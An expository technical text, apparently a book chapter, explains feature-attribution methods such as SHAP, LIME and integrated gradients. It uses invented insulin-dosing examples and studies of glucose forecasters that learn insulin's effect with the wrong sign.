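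$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the reference is an average patient with a glucose of 160, 1 unit of insulin on board and a dose of 0.3. On the straight line from this patient to the one with a glucose of 140 and 2 units on board, the dose reaches zero a third of the way along. Up to that point, the gradient is 0.02 for glucose and −0.5 for insulin on board, and after it both are zero. Glucose therefore gets −20 × 0.02 × ⅓ ≈ −0.13, and insulin on board gets 1 × −0.5 × ⅓ ≈ −0.17. These add up to −0.3, which is the second patient's dose of zero minus the reference dose, a property called *completeness*.

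Integrated gradients require a model with usable gradients, which neural networks have and decision trees do not. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each explanation. They justified the straight-line path by arguing that no other single path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and that singling out the method requires other sets of axioms.

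### Permutation importance

Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A researcher shuffles one input, such as glucose, across patients so that each patient gets someone else's value, then measures how much worse the model performs. For a glucose forecaster, the researcher can compare the predictions with the glucose that the sensor later recorded. A dosing policy has no correct dose to compare with, so the researcher can measure only how much the doses change or, in a simulator, how much reward the policy loses.

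Suppose the standard deviation across patients is 40 mg/dL for glucose and 1 unit for insulin on board. Under the invented rule, without the floor at zero, shuffling glucose changes the dose by about 1.1 units (root mean square), and shuffling insulin on board changes it by about 0.7 units. Glucose ranks first, but the numbers don't show which input raises the dose.

Shuffling treats each input as independent of the others, so it creates combinations of values that no real patient could have. It can also underrate inputs that duplicate each other. If a network spreads its reliance over nine similar glucose readings, shuffling any one of them has little effect on its output.

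*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes how well an input predicts on its own from how much it adds once all the others are known. It also defines a Shapley version, which averages what the input adds over all subsets of the other inputs. If two glucose sensors give identical readings, each is highly important by the first measure but adds nothing by the second, and the Shapley version splits the credit equally between them. A ranking of inputs is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

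### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single output by fitting a simple model around it. The method creates many variations on the patient and runs the original model $f$ on each. It then fits a short linear formula $g$ to the results, giving more weight to variations that resemble the patient:

$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

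$D$ is the distance between the patient and the variation, $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises long formulas. The explanation consists of the coefficients of $g$.

LIME assumes that the model is approximately linear near the patient. Without a floor, the invented rule is linear everywhere, so LIME finds the slopes 0.02 and −0.5. But with the floor at zero and 2 units on board, the dose stays at zero until glucose passes 170. For the patient with a glucose of 140, LIME gives glucose a slope of zero in a narrow neighbourhood and a positive slope in a wide one. Neither slope is wrong, but the result depends on the neighbourhood width $\sigma$, which the user chooses.

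The variations are random, so a second run can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model is highly nonlinear, and suggested showing users how well the formula fits the sampled outputs. Without that measure, readers of a LIME chart cannot tell whether the fit is good.

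### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates it with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in seats.

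For a dosing model, the players are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The contribution of input $i$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the $n$ inputs could be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

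The patient from the earlier example has a glucose of 220 and 2 units of insulin on board. Before either input is revealed, the dose is that of the average patient, 0.3. Revealing glucose first raises it to 0.02 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and revealing insulin on board then lowers it to 1.0. In the opposite order, the dose falls from 0.3 to −0.2 and then rises to 1.0. Glucose contributes +1.2 and insulin on board −0.5 in either order, because the rule adds its two terms. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the general formula for linear models with independent inputs, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient. Integrated gradients give the same result here.

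Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ when inputs interact. For the patient with no dose, at 140 and 2 units, revealing either input first takes the dose from 0.3 to zero, and revealing the other then changes nothing. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.15, whereas integrated gradients give −0.13 and −0.17. The difference can be much larger. Suppose that software calculates a need of 3 units but caps the dose at 1, and that both numbers are zero in the reference. Integrated gradients attribute the whole unit to the cap, while Shapley values attribute half to the cap and half to the need. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function as an example and thought that preferring either result was somewhat subjective.

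Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, absent inputs get zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes $v$, the output for each subset of inputs, as given, but a model only defines the output for the full set. Most disagreements about Shapley values are about how to define $v$.

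Computing them exactly is also expensive. The number of subsets doubles with every input, from 2,048 for the eleven inputs of the insulin pump policy described earlier to about 280 trillion for the 48 inputs of the sepsis policy. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to them, much as LIME does. Its weights are largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs:

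$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a network to predict the Shapley values for any state. If the predicted contributions don't add up to the right total, the method divides the difference equally among the inputs. The total is then always right, even if the individual contributions are inaccurate, so a correct total is not evidence of an accurate explanation.

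### The reference input

A contribution is always a difference from something. The dose of 1.0 unit has different explanations depending on the comparison:

| Reference input | Reference dose | Glucose | Insulin on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient (160 mg/dL, 1 unit) | 0.3 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| At target, no active insulin (120 mg/dL, 0 units) | 0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| The same patient an hour ago (200 mg/dL, 3 units) | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

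Every row is correct. The average patient is a suitable reference for explaining why this dose is higher than usual, and the patient at target is suitable for explaining why the rule gives any insulin at all. In the last row, insulin on board contributes positively because it has fallen from 3 units to 2, which leaves room for a larger dose. A clinician who saw only the +0.5 might wrongly conclude that the rule gives more insulin to patients who already have more on board.

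An input that equals its reference always gets an attribution of zero. If the reference is the average patient, who has 1 unit of insulin on board, then any patient with 1 unit on board gets a zero for that input, although the rule subtracts half a unit from the dose because of it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this reasonable, since an input at its average does nothing to explain a departure from the average. A small attribution therefore can't show that a policy ignores an input.

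For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a neutral reference, such as a black image, for which the output is close to zero. Medical data have no obvious equivalent. An all-zero reference would compare the patient with someone with no glucose in their blood, for whom the network's output is meaningless.

The calculation can also use many real patients as references instead of a single one, and average the results. For the linear rule, this makes no difference, because the average dose equals the dose of the average patient. With the floor at zero, or in a neural network, these two doses usually differ.

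### Filling in the inputs that are "absent"

When only glucose is known, the calculation still needs a value for insulin on board. *Marginal* (or interventional) Shapley values draw it from the whole population, regardless of the patient's glucose. The +1.2 and −0.5 were calculated this way. *Conditional* (or observational) Shapley values draw it from patients with similar glucose.

High glucose and active insulin tend to occur together, since people inject when they eat. Suppose that patients with a glucose of 220 have 2 units on board on average, and that patients with 2 units on board have an average glucose of 190. The four values of $v$ are then:

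- nothing known: 0.3
- only glucose known: 0.02 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.0
- only insulin on board known: 0.02 × 70 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4
- both known: 1.0

Glucose adds 0.7 units to the dose if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, for an average of +0.65. Insulin on board adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of +0.05. Insulin on board now appears to raise the dose, although the rule subtracts half a unit for every unit on board. This is because glucose tends to be high when 2 units are on board, and the higher expected glucose adds 0.6 to the dose while the insulin itself removes only 0.5.

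Conditional Shapley values can even credit a variable that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but its conditional Shapley values were not zero because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. Janzing and colleagues regard such results as a conceptual error. In their view, an explanation should show what happens when someone changes one of the model's inputs, which leaves the others as they were.

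Computing marginal values can mean running the model on impossible patients. For example, if a state contains nine half-hourly glucose readings, replacing some of them with another patient's could produce consecutive readings of 220, 85, 230 and 90 mg/dL. The network was not trained on anything like this, so its output may be meaningless. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* mainly uses conditional values for this reason. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so the user has to estimate it. Errors in that estimate become errors in the explanation.

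Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose, and tested this in two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's most important inputs to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose those inputs by marginal values. In the second, they used real gene data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40, because they gave credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise favours marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how informative an input is.

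Marginal values are better for checking whether a policy handles insulin correctly, because this is a form of debugging. The conditional value of +0.05 would make a correct rule look wrong. Treating all the glucose readings as a single player can limit the impossible histories, because the calculation then replaces the whole curve or none of it.

Published charts often don't make clear which version they show. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to marginal values. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another version, which uses knowledge of which inputs affect which others.

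### A dose's value or the choice of a dose

All these methods can explain any number that a model outputs, and with a reinforcement learning policy the obvious number is a Q-value. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library, applies SHAP to the Q-value of one fixed action and displays the results as a heatmap for each time step. But, like lactate in the earlier sepsis example, an input can lower the Q-value of the very dose that it leads the policy to choose. Suppose a network has learned

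$$Q(0\text{ units}) = 8 - 0.05 \times (\text{glucose} - 120)$$
$$Q(1\text{ unit}) = 7 - 0.04 \times (\text{glucose} - 120)$$

At a glucose of 160, the Q-values are 6.0 for no insulin and 5.4 for 1 unit, so the policy gives no insulin. At 240, they are 2.0 and 2.2, so it gives 1 unit. With 160 as the reference, glucose contributes −3.2 to the Q-value of the 1-unit dose, and a map of that Q-value would show high glucose counting heavily against the dose it triggered. But the Q-value of 1 unit minus that of no insulin rises from −0.6 to +0.2, so glucose contributes +0.8 to the preference for 1 unit.

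The map is easy to correct by subtracting the map for an alternative dose. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear, so the attribution for a difference between two outputs equals the difference between their attributions. Here, −3.2 − (−4.0) = +0.8. The result depends on the alternative chosen. For a policy with 25 dose combinations, sensible choices include the runner-up, no treatment and the dose the doctor had planned.

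Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA that compares the chosen action with all the others at once. It changes one input, which turns the state $s$ into $s'$, and converts the Q-values in both states into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{share}(s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = \text{share}(s) - \text{share}(s')$$

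Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, and $b$ runs through all the actions, including $\hat a$. For the patient at 240, resetting glucose to 160 lowers the share of the 1-unit dose from 0.55 to 0.35, so $\Delta p$ is about 0.20. The second part of the score measures how much the change rearranges the remaining actions among themselves. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and combines the parts in a harmonic mean:

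$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

With only two doses, nothing can be rearranged, so $K$ is 1 and the score is 0.33. With more doses and a $D_{KL}$ of 1, the score would fall to 0.28.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map and 72% with SARFA maps. With maps from two older methods, the reported figures were 41% and 25%, both lower than with no map. The method with the 25% figure plots the change in the Q-value of the chosen move, and the paper's text describes it as marginally better than no map, despite that figure.

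Discounting a piece that also changes the ranking of other moves may be sensible in chess, where moves are separate options, but doses form a scale. Rising glucose makes 2 units better than 1 and 3 better than 2, and SARFA would lower glucose's score for this pattern. The score also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the policy's choices unchanged but raise the score for glucose in the example from 0.33 to 0.94.

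### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* defines a separate $v$ for each of its three targets. For behaviour, $v(S)$ is the average probability that the policy gives a certain dose, across the states it meets that match the known inputs $S$. If the policy outputs a continuous dose, $v(S)$ is the average dose instead. For predictions, $v(S)$ is the average estimate of future reward across the same states. For outcomes, $v(S)$ is the expected reward when the policy has only the inputs in $S$ for this one dose and full information in every other state.

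The two Q-value formulas show how much an input's contributions to the behaviour, the prediction and the outcome can differ. Suppose glucose is the only input, half the states have a glucose of 160 and half 240, and the Q-values are accurate. At 240, the policy always gives 1 unit, but without the glucose value it would do so only half the time, so glucose contributes +0.5 to the behaviour. The predicted reward at 240 is 2.2, compared with an average of 4.1 over both states, so glucose contributes −1.9 to the prediction. Its contribution to the outcome is only +0.1, because choosing the dose without the glucose value would give an average reward of 2.1 at 240 instead of 2.2. High glucose therefore determines the dose and is a bad sign for the patient, but at this level the choice between the two doses makes little difference.

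Clinicians would most like to understand the outcome, but it is the hardest target to compute because it requires knowing what would happen if the policy chose doses with some information missing. A simulator can supply those results for insulin, but for sepsis they would have to come from the same kind of estimates that make off-policy evaluation unreliable.

The averages are also a problem for policies trained on hospital records, because they should cover the states that would arise under the learned policy, but the records contain the states that patients reached under their doctors' care. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* treats such data as one of the difficulties particular to explaining reinforcement learning.

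### Surrogates

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the policy. The developer runs the policy on many states, records the dose for each, and trains a readable model on these state–dose pairs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 34 studies that built surrogate policies, half of which used decision trees. *ReShap* (2026) fits three kinds of surrogate to the states a policy visits. The decision trees show if–then rules, the linear regressions give one coefficient for each input, and the logistic regressions give the probability of each action. *ReShap* also provides SHAP values for the original policy.

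A tree for the invented insulin rule might split patients at a glucose of 180 and at 1.5 units on board, and give 1 unit to everyone above both limits. The patient with a glucose of 220 and 2 units on board gets the right dose. But if their glucose rose to 260, the tree would still give 1 unit, while the rule would give 1.8. The tree's explanation, "glucose is above 180", is easy to read but doesn't show that the rule's dose rises steadily with glucose.

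Developers usually measure how often the surrogate and the policy choose the same dose. A high agreement rate can be misleading if one dose dominates. When a policy gives no vasopressor in 80% of states, a surrogate that never gives any agrees with it 80% of the time and explains nothing about the remaining 20%. The surrogate and the policy can also choose the same dose for different reasons. For example, a surrogate tree may split on lactate where the policy network uses blood pressure, if the two measurements move together. SHAP values computed for the surrogate describe the tree, not the network.

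### Attribution over time

When the input includes a patient's history, every measurement at every time step can be a separate input. Three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data at five-minute intervals give 108 inputs, and their attributions form a grid of variables by time. The grid resembles an attention map, but attribution traces the output back to the raw measurements, so the attribution for a meal at 13:30 appears at 13:30 even if the network's memory carried the information forward.

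Single cells can still be confusing, because networks often use differences between readings. Suppose a forecaster adds the change over the past half hour to the current glucose:

$$\text{forecast} = g_{now} + (g_{now} - g_{30}) = 2g_{now} - g_{30}$$

For a patient whose glucose has risen from 200 to 220 in half an hour, the forecast is 240. Against a reference with both readings at 160, the current reading contributes +120 and the earlier one −40. A reader might take the −40 to mean that high glucose earlier lowers the forecast, which makes no medical sense. The same calculation with the level and the trend as inputs gives +60 for the level and +20 for the trend.

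Adding up a row of the grid gives the total for one variable, which is +80 for glucose. Analysts who want to rank variables often add absolute values instead, which gives 160. This second total includes the full size of two large cells that mostly cancel when their signs are kept, so it makes a network that works with differences seem twice as dependent on glucose.

Conditional and marginal values also differ more in time-series data, because neighbouring readings are so similar. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for models that follow patients over time, marginal values show what the model would predict after an intervention on one input, while conditional values show what it would predict for a realistic patient with that input value.

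### Reading the plots

A *single-decision plot*, often called a force or waterfall plot, shows how the contributions lead from the reference dose to the patient's dose. For the patient with a glucose of 220 and 2 units on board, the plot starts at 0.3, moves right by 1.2 to 1.5, then moves left by 0.5 to 1.0. The colours show whether each input raised or lowered the dose. The order of the bars is a display choice and does not mean that the model processed glucose first.

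A *summary plot* covers many decisions. In the layout Prendin and colleagues describe, each row is an input and each dot is one case. A dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the input was high or low. A row is thicker where many cases have similar SHAP values, and the most important inputs are at the top. For the invented rule, the dots for high glucose would lie on the right, and the dots for high insulin on board would lie on the left. Colour is easy to misread because in a single-decision plot it shows the direction of the effect instead.

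Summary plots normally rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP value, because positive and negative values cancel in a signed average. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* proves that, in explanations of behaviour and predictions, the signed average over all the states a policy encounters is exactly zero for every input.

A *dependence plot* shows one input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For glucose in the invented rule, with marginal values, the dots form a straight line with a slope of 0.02 that crosses zero at the average glucose of 160. This crossing point is not a treatment threshold, since the rule starts adding insulin at 120. If the dots scatter vertically, glucose contributes differently to the dose for patients with the same glucose, which with marginal values means that glucose interacts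 with another input. The dose's floor at zero would cause such scatter, because extra glucose doesn't change the dose for patients with plenty of insulin on board.

Correlation between inputs can by itself produce scatter in a plot of conditional values. If the average of each input, glucose and insulin on board, is a linear function of the other and matches the averages used above, the slope for insulin on board shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.08 on average, and many patients with high insulin on board have positive values for it. The policy would appear to barely respond to active insulin, although the rule still subtracts half a unit for each unit of insulin on board.

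## Can attribution tell a safe insulin forecaster from an unsafe one?

An attribution shows whether an input raised or lowered a forecast, and an insulin dose should lower forecast glucose. Prendin and colleagues used this fact to choose between two forecasters for their dosing system, which suggests extra insulin when glucose is still above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. The forecasters were almost equally accurate, but insulin lowered the predicted glucose in only one of them.

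### Two forecasters with almost the same error

Both forecasters were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps. The researchers trained them on six weeks of data from one woman in the OhioT1DM collection and tested them on the last ten days of her data. Each network had a single layer of 64 units and received her glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. The networks differed only in how they handled doses and meals: one took them in as recorded, while the other first passed them through two fixed filters.

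For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the RMSE was 21.43 mg/dL for the raw-input network and 21.67 for the filtered one. At 60 minutes, the errors were 33.16 and 33.45. The two networks also anticipated changes in glucose equally early. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the raw-input network, whose errors were slightly lower.

The two networks' SHAP summary plots looked quite different, although current glucose had the largest SHAP values in both. In the raw-input network, insulin generally raised the forecast at both horizons, while carbohydrates raised some 30-minute forecasts and lowered others. In the filtered network, carbohydrates mostly raised the forecast and insulin mostly lowered it. For one dinner of about 90 g of carbohydrate with a bolus of more than 5 units, the filtered network's SHAP values were +0.76 for carbohydrate and −0.27 for insulin.

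### How a network learns that insulin raises glucose

People with type 1 diabetes usually inject insulin when they eat and match the dose to the carbohydrates in the meal. The two inputs therefore rise together in nearly constant proportion, a problem called collinearity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over half an hour each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 1 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 4 mg/dL, and that the patient always injects 1 unit for every 10 g. A 60 g meal comes with 6 units, and glucose rises by 60 − 24 = 36 mg/dL.

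A network could learn these two effects, or it could learn that carbohydrates do nothing and each unit of insulin raises glucose by 6 mg/dL, which again gives 36. Both versions make the same forecast for every meal, so they have the same training error. But when the patient takes 4 units without food to correct a high reading, the first version forecasts a fall of 16 mg/dL and the second a rise of 24. A dosing system for correction boluses needs the forecast in this situation.

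Poor record-keeping makes the problem worse. One OhioT1DM participant logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. When a meal is missing from the data, glucose rises after an injection with no other visible cause. Prendin and colleagues chose their patient partly because she had the most thorough meal and dose records in the dataset, but the raw-input network still got the effect of insulin wrong.

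The example also shows that an insulin input can improve accuracy even if the network hasn't learned what insulin does, because a bolus reveals that a meal has begun. Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaboNet-Bench* that a forecaster with inputs beyond glucose was notably more accurate after meals and more accurate after correction doses. The second result is more encouraging because a correction is not tied to a meal, but lower error doesn't test whether the forecaster has learned which way insulin moves glucose.

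The filters in the second network turn each dose and meal into a curve that fades over time:

$$\text{IOB}(t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} h_{ins}(k)\,\text{insulin}(t-k), \qquad \text{COB}(t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} h_{meal}(k)\,\text{CHO}(t-k)$$

IOB is insulin on board, and COB is carbohydrate on board, the part of past meals that has not yet reached the blood. The weights $h_{ins}(k)$ and $h_{meal}(k)$ give the fraction left after $k$ time steps. Prendin and colleagues set them to typical population values, with insulin fading over six hours and carbohydrates following a slow absorption curve, and kept them fixed during training. Because the two curves have different shapes, the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate on board changes in the hours after a meal, which gives the network a way to separate their effects. The filters do not specify which input raises glucose, so the network still had to learn the sign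 of each effect from the data.

### From a wrong sign to no insulin

The dosing system picks the candidate dose $i$ with the lowest cost. Suppose the forecast is $g_0$ without insulin and changes by $b$ mg/dL for each unit. The cost formula given earlier then becomes

$$J(i) = (g_0 + b\,i - 120)^2 + 10\,i^2$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best dose:

$$i^* = \frac{-b\,(g_0 - 120)}{b^2 + 10}$$

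With a forecast of 200 mg/dL and a fall of 10 mg/dL per unit, the formula gives a dose of 800/110, or about 7.3 units. If the network has instead learned that each unit raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, the formula gives a negative dose, which is impossible, so the best available dose is zero. The total penalty is 6,400 at zero units and (215 − 120)² + 90 = 9,115 at 3 units. Every extra unit moves the forecast further from the target and adds to the penalty on insulin.

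In this system, the wrong sign therefore leads to untreated high glucose rather than an overdose, partly because the system only considers a dose when glucose is above 180 mg/dL. The error could be far more dangerous if a pump applied the same cost rule all day. With a forecast of 100 mg/dL and $b = +5$, the best dose under the rule is 100/35, or about 2.9 units, which the pump would give to raise glucose toward 120 mg/dL.

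### What the replay adds

To see how much the difference would matter, the researchers used *ReplayBG*, a simulator that fits a model of glucose and insulin to a stretch of a patient's data and then replays that stretch with different doses. They searched the test data for eight-hour periods after a meal in which the patient ate nothing more and took no correction bolus, and found five.

With the raw-input network, the system suggested no insulin in any of the five periods at either horizon, so the median time in the target range stayed at the recorded 60.9%. With the filtered network and 30-minute forecasts, the system suggested a median of one bolus and 4.3 units in total, and the median time in range rose to 80.7%. With the filtered network and 60-minute forecasts, it suggested a median of 2.4 units, and the median time in range rose to 79.2%. The median time below 70 mg/dL was zero in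 every case.

This study clearly shows that two forecasters with similar errors can lead to very different treatment, but it is much weaker evidence that SHAP reliably picks the safer one. It covers one patient and five post-meal periods, and the researchers created the contrast themselves by giving one network the filters meant to fix the problem. The patient's glucose was often high and she had taken no correction in any of the periods, so many simple rules that gave some insulin might have helped, but the researchers did not compare the system with such a rule. The outcome is also simulated, and the simulator is built so that insulin lowers glucose.

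A forecaster that ignored insulin completely would also recommend no boluses, because $b$ would be 0 and the formula would give a dose of zero. The replay result therefore can't distinguish this failure from a wrong sign, but the SHAP plot can.

### Was SHAP necessary?

A simpler way to find the sign is to change the insulin dose, leave everything else alone and see whether the forecast goes up or down. The dosing system already does this every time it compares candidate doses. A plot of those forecasts would show the direction and size of the effect, in mg/dL per unit, at the moments when the system has to choose a dose. The SHAP summary plot instead covers the whole training set, including nights and ordinary meals.

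The direct test also avoids an ambiguity in SHAP, because it changes only the insulin dose and keeps the other inputs fixed. Prendin and colleagues define Shapley values with conditional averages, but their worked example uses the simple formula for independent inputs, so a reader can't be sure which version their plots show. The difference matters because conditional values can make insulin appear to raise the output of a correct model.

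SHAP is more useful when the developer doesn't know which input to suspect, because one plot covers all of them. Here it also showed that the raw-input network had not learned the effect of carbohydrates correctly. But Prendin and colleagues point out that the plots reveal a bias only when the reader combines them with physiological knowledge, in this case that insulin should lower glucose and carbohydrates should raise it.

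SHAP interaction values, a related method, measure how much two inputs together change the output beyond their separate contributions. *Explainable cluster-based learning for prediction of postprandial glycemic events* applies them to carbohydrates and boluses. Interaction values would not necessarily reveal a wrong sign. In the invented example, the network that attributes the whole rise to insulin has no interaction between the two inputs, so the interaction value is zero.

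SHAP and dose tests describe the network, not what insulin or food does in the patient's body. Prendin and colleagues illustrate this with exercise, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin and lowers glucose. If exercise distorts what the network learns about carbohydrates, a SHAP plot may show high carbohydrate intake lowering the forecast. The plot would describe the network accurately, but it would be a mistake to conclude that eating lowers the patient's glucose.

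An unexpected sign is not always an error either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) considers a test for diabetes based on blood glucose. If the patient has just eaten a lot of carbohydrate, the meal explains a high reading and diabetes becomes less likely. A good diagnostic model should therefore count the meal as evidence against diabetes, although eating carbohydrates does not prevent the disease. Insulin forecasters are easier to judge because the dosing system uses them to predict the effect of a dose, so the sign has to match the dose's actual effect.

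### The same error in newer forecasters

Two studies from 2026 used dose tests instead of SHAP and found the wrong-sign problem in many more networks. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, trained seven forecasters on simulated patients whose insulin came from a version of Control-IQ, a commercial pump algorithm. For 20 held-out patients, they changed the future insulin plan, kept the history and future meals the same, and compared each forecast with the simulator's result four hours later.

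When the background insulin changed, six of the forecasters predicted the right direction in only 4.7% to 9.5% of cases. AttenGluco, the attention-based network mentioned earlier, was one of the six and got 5.5% right. The seventh forecaster processes each input separately, so its glucose forecast can't respond to insulin at all. Predictions for boluses were better, with 48% to 86% in the right direction.

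The main explanation is the pump rather than meals. It gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so high insulin and high glucose occur together in the training data. Namazi and Shakeri found that in the ordinary simulated records, glucose was 65.5 mg/dL higher for each extra unit of background insulin. When they changed the insulin themselves, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the figures were 7.5 mg/dL higher and 3.3 mg/dL lower. The misleading association was much stronger for background insulin, which may be why the forecasters handled it so badly.

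The forecaster with the lowest score for background insulin, 4.7%, was a linear formula with 98 coefficients. Anyone can read such a formula without an attribution method, but this simpler model had learned the same misleading association from the same records.

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, found similar errors with real patient data. They trained forecasters on six to eight weeks of records from each of 25 people with automated insulin pumps. They added a correction bolus of up to 2 units when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The table shows the results for the largest bolus, next to the typical 30-minute forecast error for periods with complete insulin records.

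| Forecaster | Median error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Forecast did not rise after extra insulin |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 17.5 | 1% |
| GRU, a simpler recurrent network | 15.8 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.2 | 71% |
| PMB-NN | 16.2 | 85% |
| Physiological equation alone | 18.9 | 100% |

The most accurate forecaster in the table, the GRU, usually predicted that extra insulin would raise glucose. The test is lenient, because a forecast that does not change with the dose passes. The physiological equation passes every time because its insulin effect can only lower glucose. PMB-NN is the same convolutional network as in the row above, but its training adds a penalty for deviating from that equation. The penalty improved the network's responses to insulin with almost no change in error.

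All the networks received insulin and carbohydrate on board among their inputs, so the fix that worked for Prendin and colleagues' patient does not guarantee the right sign. The two studies are not quite comparable, though, because Prendin and colleagues replaced the raw doses and meals with the filtered versions, while the later networks received both. The later networks' data also came from pumps that respond to high glucose, and filtering does not remove that source of confusion.

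### The right direction is not enough

A forecaster can correctly predict the direction of a bolus's effect and still lead to a bad dose. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulations, the linear formula got the direction right in 86% of cases, more often than any other forecaster. But when they used it to choose from a menu of bolus plans, they got the plan with the lowest simulated risk in only 6% of episodes, compared with 31% for the best forecaster. Always choosing the same option would have been right in 47.5% of episodes, although the researchers picked that option with hindsight. Their scoring also stopped after four hours, which may have favoured large doses by leaving out later low blood sugar.

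The size of the insulin effect matters because the dosing rule uses it to calculate the dose. In Zhang, Que and Wang's study, a 2-unit correction lowered PMB-NN's 60-minute forecast by a median of 3.9 mg/dL, or about 2 mg/dL per unit. If Prendin and colleagues' rule were used with this network, which nobody has proposed, it would choose about 11 units for a forecast of 200 mg/dL. If each unit actually lowered glucose by 10 mg/dL within the hour, the best dose under the same rule would be 7.3 units. A SHAP plot for such a network would still show insulin on the correct side of zero, so a reader who checked only the sign would approve it.

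This also limits how much a plot that looks right can reassure us. Taku and colleagues present a SHAP plot in which higher bolus doses mostly lower predicted glucose, as physiology predicts, with contributions from about −10 to +5. The plot does not establish that the predicted fall is the right size for choosing a dose.

### When recent glucose dominates

Attribution studies of glucose forecasters most often find that recent glucose matters most. In *Enhanced glucose forecasting using recurrent neural network and advanced feature engineering*, average glucose over the past hour has a mean absolute SHAP value of 13.0, compared with 5.0 for the next-highest input, the glucose trend. Every input in that ranking comes from the glucose readings or the clock, so the ranking doesn't show how the network would treat an insulin dose.

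Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026) reached a similar result on a much larger scale in *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework*. They used records from 736 people with type 1 diabetes to train three kinds of network to predict the risk of low or high glucose over the next 30 to 120 minutes. In the network that used only the glucose sequence, attribution was concentrated on the latest readings. A second network also used laboratory results, personal details and information about gaps in monitoring. Glucose history dominated most of its predictions, but the monitoring information contributed more to some longer-range forecasts of low glucose.

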